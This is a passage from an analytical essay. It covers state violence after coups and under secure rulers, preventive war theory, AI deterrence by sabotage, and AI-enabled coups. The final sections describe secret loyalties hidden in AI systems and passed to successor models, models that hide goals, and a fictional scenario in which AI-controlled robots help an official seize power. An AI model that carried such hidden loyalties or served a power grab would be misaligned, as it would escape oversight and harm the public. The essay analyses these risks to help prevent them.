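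Successful and failed coups both usually follow a crisis, so comparing them can help separate the effects of a takeover from those of the crisis before it. If repression rose much more after successful coups, the takeover itself would be the likely cause. But Curtice and Arnon find that respect for rights declines after both. The cause could therefore be the crisis, the coup attempt or the rulers' fear of another one.

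The choice of countries introduces a further bias. Chile and Argentina have detailed records because so many people died that later governments set up commissions to investigate, and Indonesia is also famous because of its death toll. Less deadly dictatorships get less attention, and their violence can follow a different pattern. Freire and colleagues report 434 victims of Brazil's military regime from 1964 to 1985 and 424 of Paraguay's dictatorship from 1954 to 1989. In both countries, the violence was spread fairly evenly over the period, with no early peak like Chile's.

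## Mass killing by rulers who were already secure

The dictatorships in Brazil and Paraguay had no early peak in killing, but they killed relatively few people. Rulers who killed on an enormous scale long after taking power are stronger evidence against the claim about consolidation. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) reports from Soviet records that the secret police shot 1,118 people in 1936 and 681,692 over the next two years. By 1937 the Communist Party had ruled for twenty years, and Joseph Stalin had dominated it for about eight.

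Two other cases are larger. China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958, led to a famine that killed perhaps 30 million people. In the Holocaust, Germany and its helpers killed millions of Jews. *The Scale and Nature of German and Soviet Repression and Mass Killings* (Wheatcroft, 1996) gives 5.6 to 5.9 million as the accepted range. If Stalin, Mao and Hitler were secure at the time, the claim is wrong about a large share of the people governments killed in the twentieth century, even if it is right about most coups.

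### Stalin's terror, 1937–38

The killing followed quotas. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes a telegram of 3 July 1937 in which Stalin gave sixty-five regions five days to list enemies "to be shot". According to an anniversary article from the Hoover Institution, the secret police issued Order No. 00447 at the end of that month, with quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. Regional officials kept asking Moscow for higher quotas. The operation was supposed to last four months but lasted sixteen, and *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, a web history by The Dmitriev Affair, puts the number of people shot under the order at 387,000.

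Few of the victims had any power, and the first people targeted could not have removed Stalin. According to a 2008 review of Nicolas Werth's *L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs*, they included repeat offenders, people without a fixed home, former political activists and people who had joined peasant revolts.

Senior army officers perhaps could have. The police arrested the most prominent of them, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, in May 1937, and executed him and seven other commanders in June. No unit tried to rescue them, and historians have found no good evidence of a military plot. The mass shootings began nearly eight weeks after these executions. Order No. 00447 and a parallel operation against ethnic Poles, which killed about 111,000 people, account for almost three-quarters of the recorded executions.

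Stalin had dangerous enemies abroad, but fear of invasion doesn't explain the timing of the killings very well. Getty and colleagues note that the authorities suspected "fifth columns" of people who would help an invader, and that in early 1939 about 2.7 percent of Soviet Poles were in the harshest labour camps, compared with 0.84 percent of Russians. But the danger grew after 1938, and Germany invaded in 1941, yet figures in a later article by Wheatcroft show only about 54,000 political executions from 1939 to 1952. That count omits some large killings, including wartime shootings of deserters, but even a big correction would leave the rate far below that of 1937–38.

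Stalin also stopped the terror without much difficulty. A decree halted the mass operations in November 1938, and the head of the secret police, Nikolai Yezhov, resigned about a week later without resisting. A ruler in danger from the security services would have found this much harder.

The terror shows that a ruler with no serious rival at home can kill at an extraordinary rate. It doesn't show that the regime's first consolidation was mild, because the records used here begin in 1921 and omit most of the civil war in which the Communists first secured their rule. They killed a great many people in that war, and in some months they may have killed even faster than during the terror.

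### The Great Leap famine

The Chinese Communists won their civil war in 1949, and by 1958 no army on the mainland could have overthrown them. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state used those reports to decide how much grain to take. Estimates of the resulting deaths, most of which occurred between 1959 and 1961, range from about 15 million to 45 million or more.

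The nearest thing to a rival was the defence minister, Peng Dehuai. At a party meeting in July 1959, he gave Mao a private letter criticising the Leap. Peng had armed followers, so he counts as an elite rival by van der Maat's standard, but his letter didn't ask for Mao's removal. Mao told the meeting that he would raise a new army if the existing one followed Peng, but said he thought the army would follow him instead. Within weeks the party leadership had condemned Peng, and no troops moved to help him.

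People were already starving in some provinces before Peng wrote the letter, so this quarrel can't have started the famine. But it probably made the famine worse, because officials who admitted to shortages now risked punishment as Peng's sympathisers. The 1959 harvest was about 15 percent smaller than the 1958 harvest, but the state collected more grain and exported about four million tonnes.

Deliberate killing in China fits the claim better. By its own count, the government executed about 710,000 people in a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" that began in October 1950, when the new state was a year old and entering the Korean War. The Leap is therefore a problem for the claim mainly if deaths from hunger count as violence. It may be a problem even if they don't, because the historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million people died from beatings or torture during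 the Leap, though other historians doubt his estimate.

### The Holocaust

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and removed most domestic threats within about eighteen months. The government banned all other parties, Hitler had the leaders of the Nazi Party's own militia killed, and in August 1934 the army swore an oath of personal loyalty to him. Wheatcroft reports that repression before 1938 was much lower than early post-war accounts suggested, and that the main targets were communists and socialists.

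The mass killing came later. Repression grew worse after Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and mobile squads began killing Jews on a huge scale after it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Wheatcroft attributes at least 700,000 deaths to these squads and their accomplices, between 1.1 and 1.5 million to Auschwitz, and about 1.5 million to the other death camps. Most of the Jewish victims died between the summer of 1941 and early 1943.

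Hitler faced little risk of removal from inside Germany when the killing was at its worst. The victory over France in 1940 had made him extremely popular. Some generals had discussed a coup in 1938 but never attempted one, and by the time officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944, most of the victims were already dead.

The risk from abroad was much higher, and Allied armies destroyed the regime in 1945. Secure control, as defined earlier, also requires safety from foreign states, and Hitler probably lost that by December 1941, when the attack on Moscow failed and Germany declared war on the United States. So during the Holocaust, Hitler was secure at home but fighting a war he could lose. His victims could not have defeated him, though, and killing them used trains and guards that the army could have used.

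### Were these new rounds of consolidation?

A defender of the claim could reply that a ruler's security is never permanent. Stalin and Mao may have been consolidating again, this time against colleagues in their own parties, and Hitler may have been consolidating in newly conquered land. This is reasonable, but it requires evidence other than the killings themselves that these rulers were in danger. *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017), a discussion of Sheena Greitens's work on security forces, includes a similar warning.

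| Killing | Who might have removed the ruler | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet army purge, 1937–38 | Senior officers, though there was no known plot | Possibly |
| Soviet mass operations, 1937–38 | Nobody at home; perhaps Germany or Japan later | Hardly |
| Soviet killing of Polish prisoners, 1940 | Nobody soon, but control of eastern Poland was months old | Yes, for the conquered land |
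| Great Leap famine | Peng, in theory, from July 1959 | Not for its start; partly for its later course |
| Holocaust | Allied armies | No, though conquest brought most victims within reach |

The Soviet killing of Polish prisoners is the clearest example of why a government might kill defeated opponents instead of merely disarming them. In 1940, months after annexing eastern Poland, Soviet leaders ordered the secret police to shoot 25,700 detained Poles, Belorussians and Ukrainians. Wheatcroft puts the number killed at 21,857. A Polish government in exile still had forces in the field, and many of the prisoners were army officers who could have commanded a resistance movement if released.

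The reply has some factual basis for the Holocaust, because most of the victims lived in places that Germany took over in 1939 or later. Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933, so the regime couldn't have killed millions of Jews without conquering other countries. But a government trying to secure new territory would concentrate on people who could organise resistance. The Germans also killed infants and the very old, and they deported Jews from Berlin, where the regime had been in charge since 1933, and from Amsterdam two years after the Dutch surrender.

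The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, supports the reply better than the Leap does. Senior colleagues had taken over much of the daily work of government after the famine, so Mao had lost some power. But the army stayed loyal, and soldiers and local authorities did much of the killing in 1968. By then Mao's main target, the head of state Liu Shaoqi, had been under house arrest for about a year.

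The reply therefore rescues the claim for some purges and for some killings in conquered land, but not for most of the deaths.

### Why quiet can mislead

Many secure rulers kill very few people, and these cases seem to support the claim best. But Kalyvas pointed out that successful terror also leaves few dead. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue that authoritarian rulers stay in power mainly through security agencies that routinely stop opponents from organising. An agency that reads letters, plants informers and gets critics sacked may rarely need to kill anyone.

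In their model, the agents who do this work can demand a larger share of the ruler's income or enrich themselves through corruption that doesn't reduce it. Even so, both the ruler and the agents do better when corruption isn't possible, and the ruler is more likely to survive, because corruption distracts agents from preventing threats. A country that is calm under a corrupt police force is therefore probably less stable than it looks.

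Researchers usually study repression by looking at how governments respond to protests, which misses most preventive repression. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) gets around part of this problem by using rainfall, which affects whether people protest but which governments don't control. With data from African provinces and American states, it finds that dissent has no significant effect on later repression where governments also repress preventively. A researcher who counted only crackdowns might conclude that such a government was indifferent to protest, when it had stopped most protests from happening.

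If a country has few protests and nearly all of them are unexpected, it is more likely to be quiet because of its police than because people are content. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) shows in a model that preventive repression makes protests less predictable. Police block the marches they see coming, so the ones that take place are mostly those nobody foresaw. Andirin and colleagues also built a database of security alerts, which record whether there was advance warning of a protest.

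The most repressive governments may also be among the least openly violent. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) presents a model in which rulers who can suppress political action completely do so, while those with more moderate capacity may allow open opposition. The second group could easily have more clashes and deaths.

Prevention can also involve killing. Sun's *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* studies when autocrats repress people indiscriminately to deter opposition before it forms. The Soviet mass operations were partly preventive, since the police shot people for what they might do in a future war. After 1938 executions became much rarer, but mass imprisonment continued. Getty and colleagues report about 2 million people in camps, colonies and prisons at the start of 1939, and about 2.5 million in camps and colonies alone in 1952.

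### Regimes whose violence rises, falls or stays level

Whether a government prevents opposition quietly or violently may depend on how it built its security forces. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, argues that new autocrats must choose which threat to build these forces against. Those who mainly fear a coup divide them into competing agencies and recruit from a narrow, trusted group. This makes plotting harder, but the agents know little about the wider population and have more incentive to use violence. Autocrats who mainly fear an uprising build a single force with informers throughout society, which can find opponents early and so kills fewer people. Since these organisations are hard to change, the threat a ruler feared at the start can affect how many people die decades later.

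This would explain why violence changes over time in such different ways across dictatorships. In Taiwan, government forces killed thousands of people in the early years but executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule. In the Philippines, violence rose steadily under Ferdinand Marcos, and in South Korea it went up and down. Greitens's staffing figures fit the theory fairly well. Taiwan had one internal security officer for every 132 people, while the Philippines had one for every 492 in 1976 and one for every 1,120 in the 1980s. North Korea is a reason not to read too much into these figures, because it had about as many officers per person as Taiwan but is known for violent repression.

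Violence fell as the claim predicts only in Taiwan, but the Philippines and South Korea are weaker counterexamples than they seem. In the Philippines, violence may have risen because Marcos was losing control. He faced a growing communist insurgency by the early 1980s, and mutinous officers and huge crowds forced him out in 1986. In South Korea, violence peaked in May 1980, when soldiers killed around 200 people or more in the city of Gwangju. General Chun Doo-hwan had seized control of the army five months earlier and had not yet become president, so the peak came while he was consolidating power, although the regime as a whole was much older.

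*Centralization & Strategic State Violence* (Livengood 2019), an undergraduate thesis that builds on Greitens, starts from the view that a sensible ruler would use a short burst of violence and then become more selective. Livengood notes that some regimes instead keep repression constant or increase it, and suggests that a central agency helps regimes limit it. The thesis compares Chile, which set up such an agency, with Argentina, which didn't. But most of the fall in killing in Chile came before the end of 1973, and its agency, the DINA, didn't formally exist until June 1974. Centralisation may have helped to keep killing low, but it can't have caused most of the drop.

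Studies of many countries give a mixed picture of how security affects violence. *The Grim Reaper* (Alemán 2021) compared 121 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that military dictatorships relied more on torture and political killings, while communist ones relied more on restricting speech, travel and association. But averages across countries can hide catastrophes. Alemán also points out that some of the worst campaigns of terror, including Stalin's and Mao's, came under communist leaders with "complete hegemony" over party and society.

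Security might also make catastrophes more likely, because rulers have to be less arbitrary when insiders could depose them. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a study of how much influence elites have over dictators, cites evidence that dictatorships become more violent when one person dominates them. This conflicts with van der Maat's finding that rivalry at the top drives mass killing, unless the effect depends on the kind of rival. A ruler may fear isolated generals but be restrained only by colleagues who can act together.

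### Death rates and death tolls

The Soviet figures from Getty and colleagues show how far decades of slower killing can outweigh a short burst.

| Deaths | Total | Months | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet executions, 1937–38 | 681,692 | 24 | 28,400 |
| Soviet labour-camp deaths, 1934–53 | 1,053,829 | 240 | 4,400 |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | about 30 million | 36 | about 830,000 |

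The camps killed people at less than a sixth of the rate of the executions, but over twenty years they killed about 50% more people than the executions did. The true number of camp deaths is higher, because officials often released prisoners who were about to die. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, found a 1943 instruction that forbade officials to count such deaths. Partly for this reason, Ellman estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in 1937–38, well above the number of recorded executions.

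Even that is only about a tenth of the roughly 10 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) that Ellman gives for the Soviet Union between 1926 and 1939. Famine caused a large part of the rest. Wheatcroft blames the famine on criminal neglect and has found no evidence that Stalin intended it to kill. Others, particularly historians of Ukraine, believe that he used hunger as a weapon.

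Famines also show how much harm a ruler can do when nobody can correct a mistake. Peng warned Mao in July 1959. Peng's removal made Mao more secure but prolonged the famine, and the government didn't begin a serious retreat from the Leap until late 1960. At the famine's average rate, each month of delay meant about 830,000 more deaths.

Less dramatic mistakes can add up in the same way. Suppose a government ruling 50 million people neglects its hospitals, and one extra person in every thousand dies each year as a result. Those 50,000 deaths a year might attract little notice, but after thirty years the total would be 1.5 million. If AI allowed the same rulers to stay in power permanently, the total would have no obvious limit. Such deaths are much harder to count than executions, because researchers have to estimate how many people would have died under a different government.

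## Attacks by foreign rivals while one state pulls ahead

A ruler who is safe at home, as Hitler was, can still fall to foreign armies. A country that is gaining power relative to other states faces the same commitment problem with them as a new ruler does with rivals at home. But unlike the new ruler, it can't dismiss or arrest these rivals, who have their own armies and sometimes nuclear weapons.

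### Before or after the overtaking

A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) introduced power transition theory. In this theory, one dominant state largely sets the rules of trade and diplomacy, and peace lasts while that state is far ahead. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes those rules reaches roughly the same strength, usually by industrialising quickly. The theory contradicts what many people once assumed, that states keep the peace when they are about equally strong.

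Organski at first expected impatient challengers to attack before they caught up. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output from the 1860s to the 1970s to measure power. Among the strongest states, major war broke out in five of the ten cases in which one country was overtaking another, and in none of the other cases. The wars came after the overtaking, contrary to Organski's original expectation. But the sample is tiny, and the two world wars account for much of it.

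Scholars still dispute whether war comes before or after one state overtakes another, because the answer depends partly on which two countries they compare. Germany's economy had passed Britain's by 1914, so the First World War came after that overtaking. But German leaders also feared Russia, which was expanding its army and railways and would be much harder to beat by about 1917. Germany was about to fall behind Russia and attacked before that happened. Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually start this way, with a strong state that expects to decline.

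### How often rising states are attacked

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position to fight later, whether or not its rival is planning an attack. In a preemptive war, the state attacks because it thinks its rival is about to. Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816.

Estimates of how often power shifts lead to war vary widely. The historian A. J. P. Taylor judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Graham Allison examined sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve wars. Neither is a good guide to the risk. Taylor looked only at wars, so he left out the shifts that passed peacefully. Allison's cases are famous rivalries, and the rising power started some of the twelve wars.

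A preventive attack responds to future power, so a better test needs a measure of what leaders expected. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson built one for *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), using a statistical model to forecast each state's strength. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start one against it. This supports the theory but doesn't show that preventive wars are common. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (2021), Benson and Smith note that new alliances can shift power considerably but rarely provoke preventive wars. They argue that allies can avoid provoking an enemy by offering it concessions, if they also limit how strong the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect.

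Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising side made an offer, and the declining side accepted it or fought. The rising side's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Players fought less when this increase was smaller, when the rising side could bind itself to a promise, and when they could talk or met repeatedly. The players weren't leaders deciding whether to go to war, but the researchers could vary one condition at a time, which isn't possible with historical cases.

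Powell compares the bargaining surplus with the shift in power in a single round, but some shifts take years, and Colin Krainin later extended the argument to shifts that last several rounds. In the earlier example, a war destroys a fifth of the prize and the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.8. If the rise takes seven equal steps, the largest one-round shift is only 0.85, far below the surplus of 4. But at best, peace gives the declining side all of the next seven pies and then whatever the rising side couldn't win by fighting. That is worth 11.06 pies, slightly less than the 11.2 it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks.

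If power shifts slowly at first and then jumps, the declining state may do better to wait, collecting concessions during the slow years and attacking just before the jump. To do this, it must predict when the jump will come, which states often can't do.

*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a summary of work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argues that this uncertainty is the main cause of preventive war. If rivals could see every weapons programme, a state wouldn't start a dangerous one, because it would expect to be attacked. When a state might escape notice, it may be tempted to build weapons in secret and reveal them once they are finished. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't building weapons.

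### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI to create the same danger. In their view, a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent. They argue that rivals would sabotage any bid for such dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

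Rivals would first have to detect the bid. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this is feasible because intelligence agencies already spy on one another's technology and most AI companies have lax security. The most advanced systems also need data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground.

The threatened actions would escalate. A rival might begin by secretly sabotaging a company's AI training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. These actions would do damage before the leading state had attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare them to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

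*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. A lead of a few months may not matter much while progress is slow. If thousands of AI systems are improving their own successors, the same lead could become too large for rivals to close.

MAIM also requires restraint from both sides. The leading state has to stop short of the red line, allow some inspection and avoid protecting its data centres so heavily that its rivals panic. Its rivals have to start with mild sabotage and spare data centres that only run consumer services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

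*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reduces the argument to three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, it would therefore resort to sabotage, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only about one in three.

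### Whether a rival could tell when to act

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which of these steps would lead China to attack. Each might look too minor to justify an attack, even if together they led to American dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a specific activity and would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to disrupt it. They also argue that a vague red line can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies.

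That comparison isn't very reassuring, because everybody would notice a collapse of the power grid, but a laboratory run entirely by AI may look much like one run mostly by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line separates fully autonomous research from AI-assisted research, and companies may cross it gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering.

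In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies would look at the right things. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. AI development is also spread across many laboratories, and spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

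A government could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI program. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American agencies overlook a powerful new model design until it is too late. If progress is fast, a frightened government can't wait long for better evidence. It may also expect its rival to be equally frightened, which gives it another reason to strike first.

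Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they argue would create the same fears without MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but their remedy still depends on seeing what the other side is doing, and the inspection methods they hope for are at an early stage.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Even a rival that recognised its chance to attack might not take it. By Powell's reasoning, no shift in power justifies a war that destroys half of what the two sides are fighting over, and a nuclear war between China and the United States could destroy far more. Sabotage seems able to stop the leader without that loss, but it could fail or escalate.

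In the RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that data centres can be rebuilt and training moved elsewhere. They also think China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response.

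The threat may also give the leading state little reason to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that MAIM would deter states from trying.

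Mazarr's more basic objection is that there may be no decisive moment. On this view, superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, and discoveries will take years to turn into weapons or products. If so, neither side would face the sudden jump that makes an attack tempting. Mazarr accepts that governments could still behave dangerously if they believed such a jump was coming, but sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials believe this.

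Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over seemingly harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed, they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A conflict could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

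The attacker might be the leading state instead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which matches people at most cognitive tasks. It judges war unlikely overall, but finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that gets AGI first can foresee losing its advantage when others catch up, which gives it a declining power's motive for preventive war. It may also have better means of attack. A state can therefore still have a motive for violence after taking the lead, as a new ruler can after taking the capital.

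### When the leader is most exposed

MAIM's supporters and critics give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep them visible and vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden them, so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed, and to promise publicly not to attack China's AI programme. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

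Hardening a programme by itself makes an attack less rewarding, which should help keep the peace, but it could also remove the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missile strikes would be left, making the situation dangerously unstable. Concealing a programme seems riskier than hardening it, because Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that rivals who can't see it may attack on suspicion.

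The leading state is most exposed to attack after its rivals notice its lead and before that lead is large enough to protect it. If rivals notice the lead in January and it would become decisive a year later, doubling the speed of progress would leave them six months to act instead of twelve. They would have fewer chances to attack, but they would also fall behind twice as fast, so they would have less reason to wait for good evidence.

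Secrecy would also cut the period to six months if nobody suspected the lead until July. But rivals know that a leader might be hiding its progress, so they may attack the previous autumn because of a rumour, or bomb a country that has no such project. Imperfect secrecy therefore spreads the danger over a longer period and to states that aren't ahead, whereas speed concentrates it in a few months. If a project were both fast and secret, rivals would have very little time to act after the first clear sign of it, so they might decide in advance to act on weaker evidence.

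## How AI changes a power grab by a small group

A government that races ahead of its foreign rivals in AI may be building a tool that a few of its own people can use against it. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group relies on advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in detail how one might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk.

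Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can obstruct a coup by refusing to cooperate. AI systems that outperform human experts, together with robots that can replace soldiers, would remove the need for their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues stress that such systems would have to be far more capable than those that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

### Loyal machines and unequal access

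"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where developers openly build an AI system to obey one person or small group. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If war seemed close, the army might deploy them before anyone had settled how the robots should respond to an illegal order.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or small group. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of a company's researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually, systems with the same loyalty could be running the army's weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception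 achieved so far as basic and easy to discover.

The last risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. With equal access, opponents could keep one another in check. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. A company four months ahead would then lead its rivals by as much as ChatGPT led GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. This estimate is a guess, because nobody has observed AI doing all AI research.

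Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because people with weaker AI would struggle to detect a loyalty that stronger AI had hidden.

### Routes to a coup

Military AI could lead to a coup in four ways. The army's machines might obey one person because of a flawed command structure, or they might have secret loyalties. Someone with superior hacking tools might disable some of the machines and take over the rest. Finally, a company or official might use AI to design and manufacture weapons in secret, without human workers who could report it.

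The fifth route is political. A leader replaces officials with obedient AI systems, uses AI to win elections and prosecute opponents selectively, and removes checks on their power one at a time until no court or parliament can resist.

| Route | What it needs | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed military command | Machines that can replace soldiers and obey one person | Armed drones, in armies that still depend on soldiers |
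| Secret loyalty | A hidden aim that survives testing | Simple laboratory demonstrations |
| Hacking | A large lead in hacking, and many armed machines to hack | Strong hacking models, but no largely automated army |
| Secret build-up of force | Automated weapons research and factories | Nothing close |
| Erosion from within | A leader who can outmanoeuvre other institutions | Cases without advanced AI, such as Venezuela |

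None of the military routes requires controlling the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a plotter might need to control only a tenth of the army's AI systems if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

There has already been a mild case of exclusive access to a dangerous capability. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post, connects the hacking route to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now make the strongest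 public models, and none is far ahead, but the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models.

AI also does a growing share of the research at these companies. The more dangerous scenarios require AI to do nearly all the research, because human researchers might notice a secret project and report it.

Davidson and colleagues note that militaries design their AI systems to follow instructions and rely on human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If an army replaced those operators with AI and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

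### Where the seizure ends

In one scenario, the American government puts a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, in charge of all advanced AI development in 2030. Reeves replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that obey only Reeves, then has them hide the same loyalty in everything they design. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks that contain this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares a new government.

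The seizure starts when the robots move and ends when Reeves controls the military command and the main ministries, possibly the same day. Consolidation then lasts as long as someone could still remove Reeves, perhaps the crew of a missile submarine, engineers who know how to regain control of the robots, or a foreign state with nuclear weapons. Reeves could be safe from rivals at home within hours if robots make up almost the whole army, but if they make up a tenth, consolidation could take months and look much like the aftermath of an ordinary coup.

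The best chance to stop Reeves comes before the seizure. For years, a few generals could have had Reeves arrested, but they didn't know that power was shifting. Anyone who started looking for danger on the day of the coup would miss this period. The scenario is only an illustration, though, and was written to include all three risk factors.

### A shift too fast to fight over

AI could make shifts in power larger and faster, which by Powell's reasoning would make fighting more likely. But a shift that nobody foresees may not cause any fighting.

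In the earlier example, the militia attacks first if it knows that the government's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.8, because it can expect 11.2 pies from fighting now. If it learns of the jump only afterwards, it can expect just 3.2 pies from fighting and will settle for very little.

Suppose the militia only suspects that a jump is coming. The government offers it this round's whole pie, and the militia expects later offers to match only what it could get by fighting. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.95 × 11.2 = 11.64 pies if there is no jump, and 1 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 4.04 if there is. The militia does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a jump is above about 6 percent. If it instead expects the best later terms that the government could credibly promise, it attacks only if it thinks that chance is above about 56 percent.

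Secrecy prevents a fight only if rivals have almost no suspicion, or if they trust the government to be generous later. Neither seems likely once people know that AI could be used for a coup. Generals might then arrest an AI executive who was not planning one.

AI could also make a seizure of power less destructive, since hacking an army's machines does less damage than fighting them. If taking power would destroy only 2 percent of what is at stake, patient rivals have reason to fight over any expected shift in power of more than about 2 percentage points. There might then be many more attempts to take power, with fewer deaths in each.

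Davidson expects a leader with a robot army to use little force. In the interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, which argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they think will win. A leader whose machines obviously can't lose may therefore face little resistance. The leader would also want to look legitimate, so the drones would probably send protesters home rather than shoot them all. People who refused to cooperate would lose their jobs or go to prison.

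Singh's evidence comes from real coups, but the rest of the argument is conjecture, and it assumes that everyone can see the leader's strength. Hidden software is much harder to show than tanks, so a leader whose machines were secretly loyal might have to use them before anyone believed it. Licht and Allen find that leaders who break with the old regime repress more at first, which suggests that such a demonstration could be violent.

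### Surveillance in place of informers

Surveillance could give rulers the names of opponents, which in Kalyvas's theory come mostly from civilians who feel safe enough to inform. It also needs far fewer people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens, whereas a government can now buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform already links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that might signal unrest, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026).

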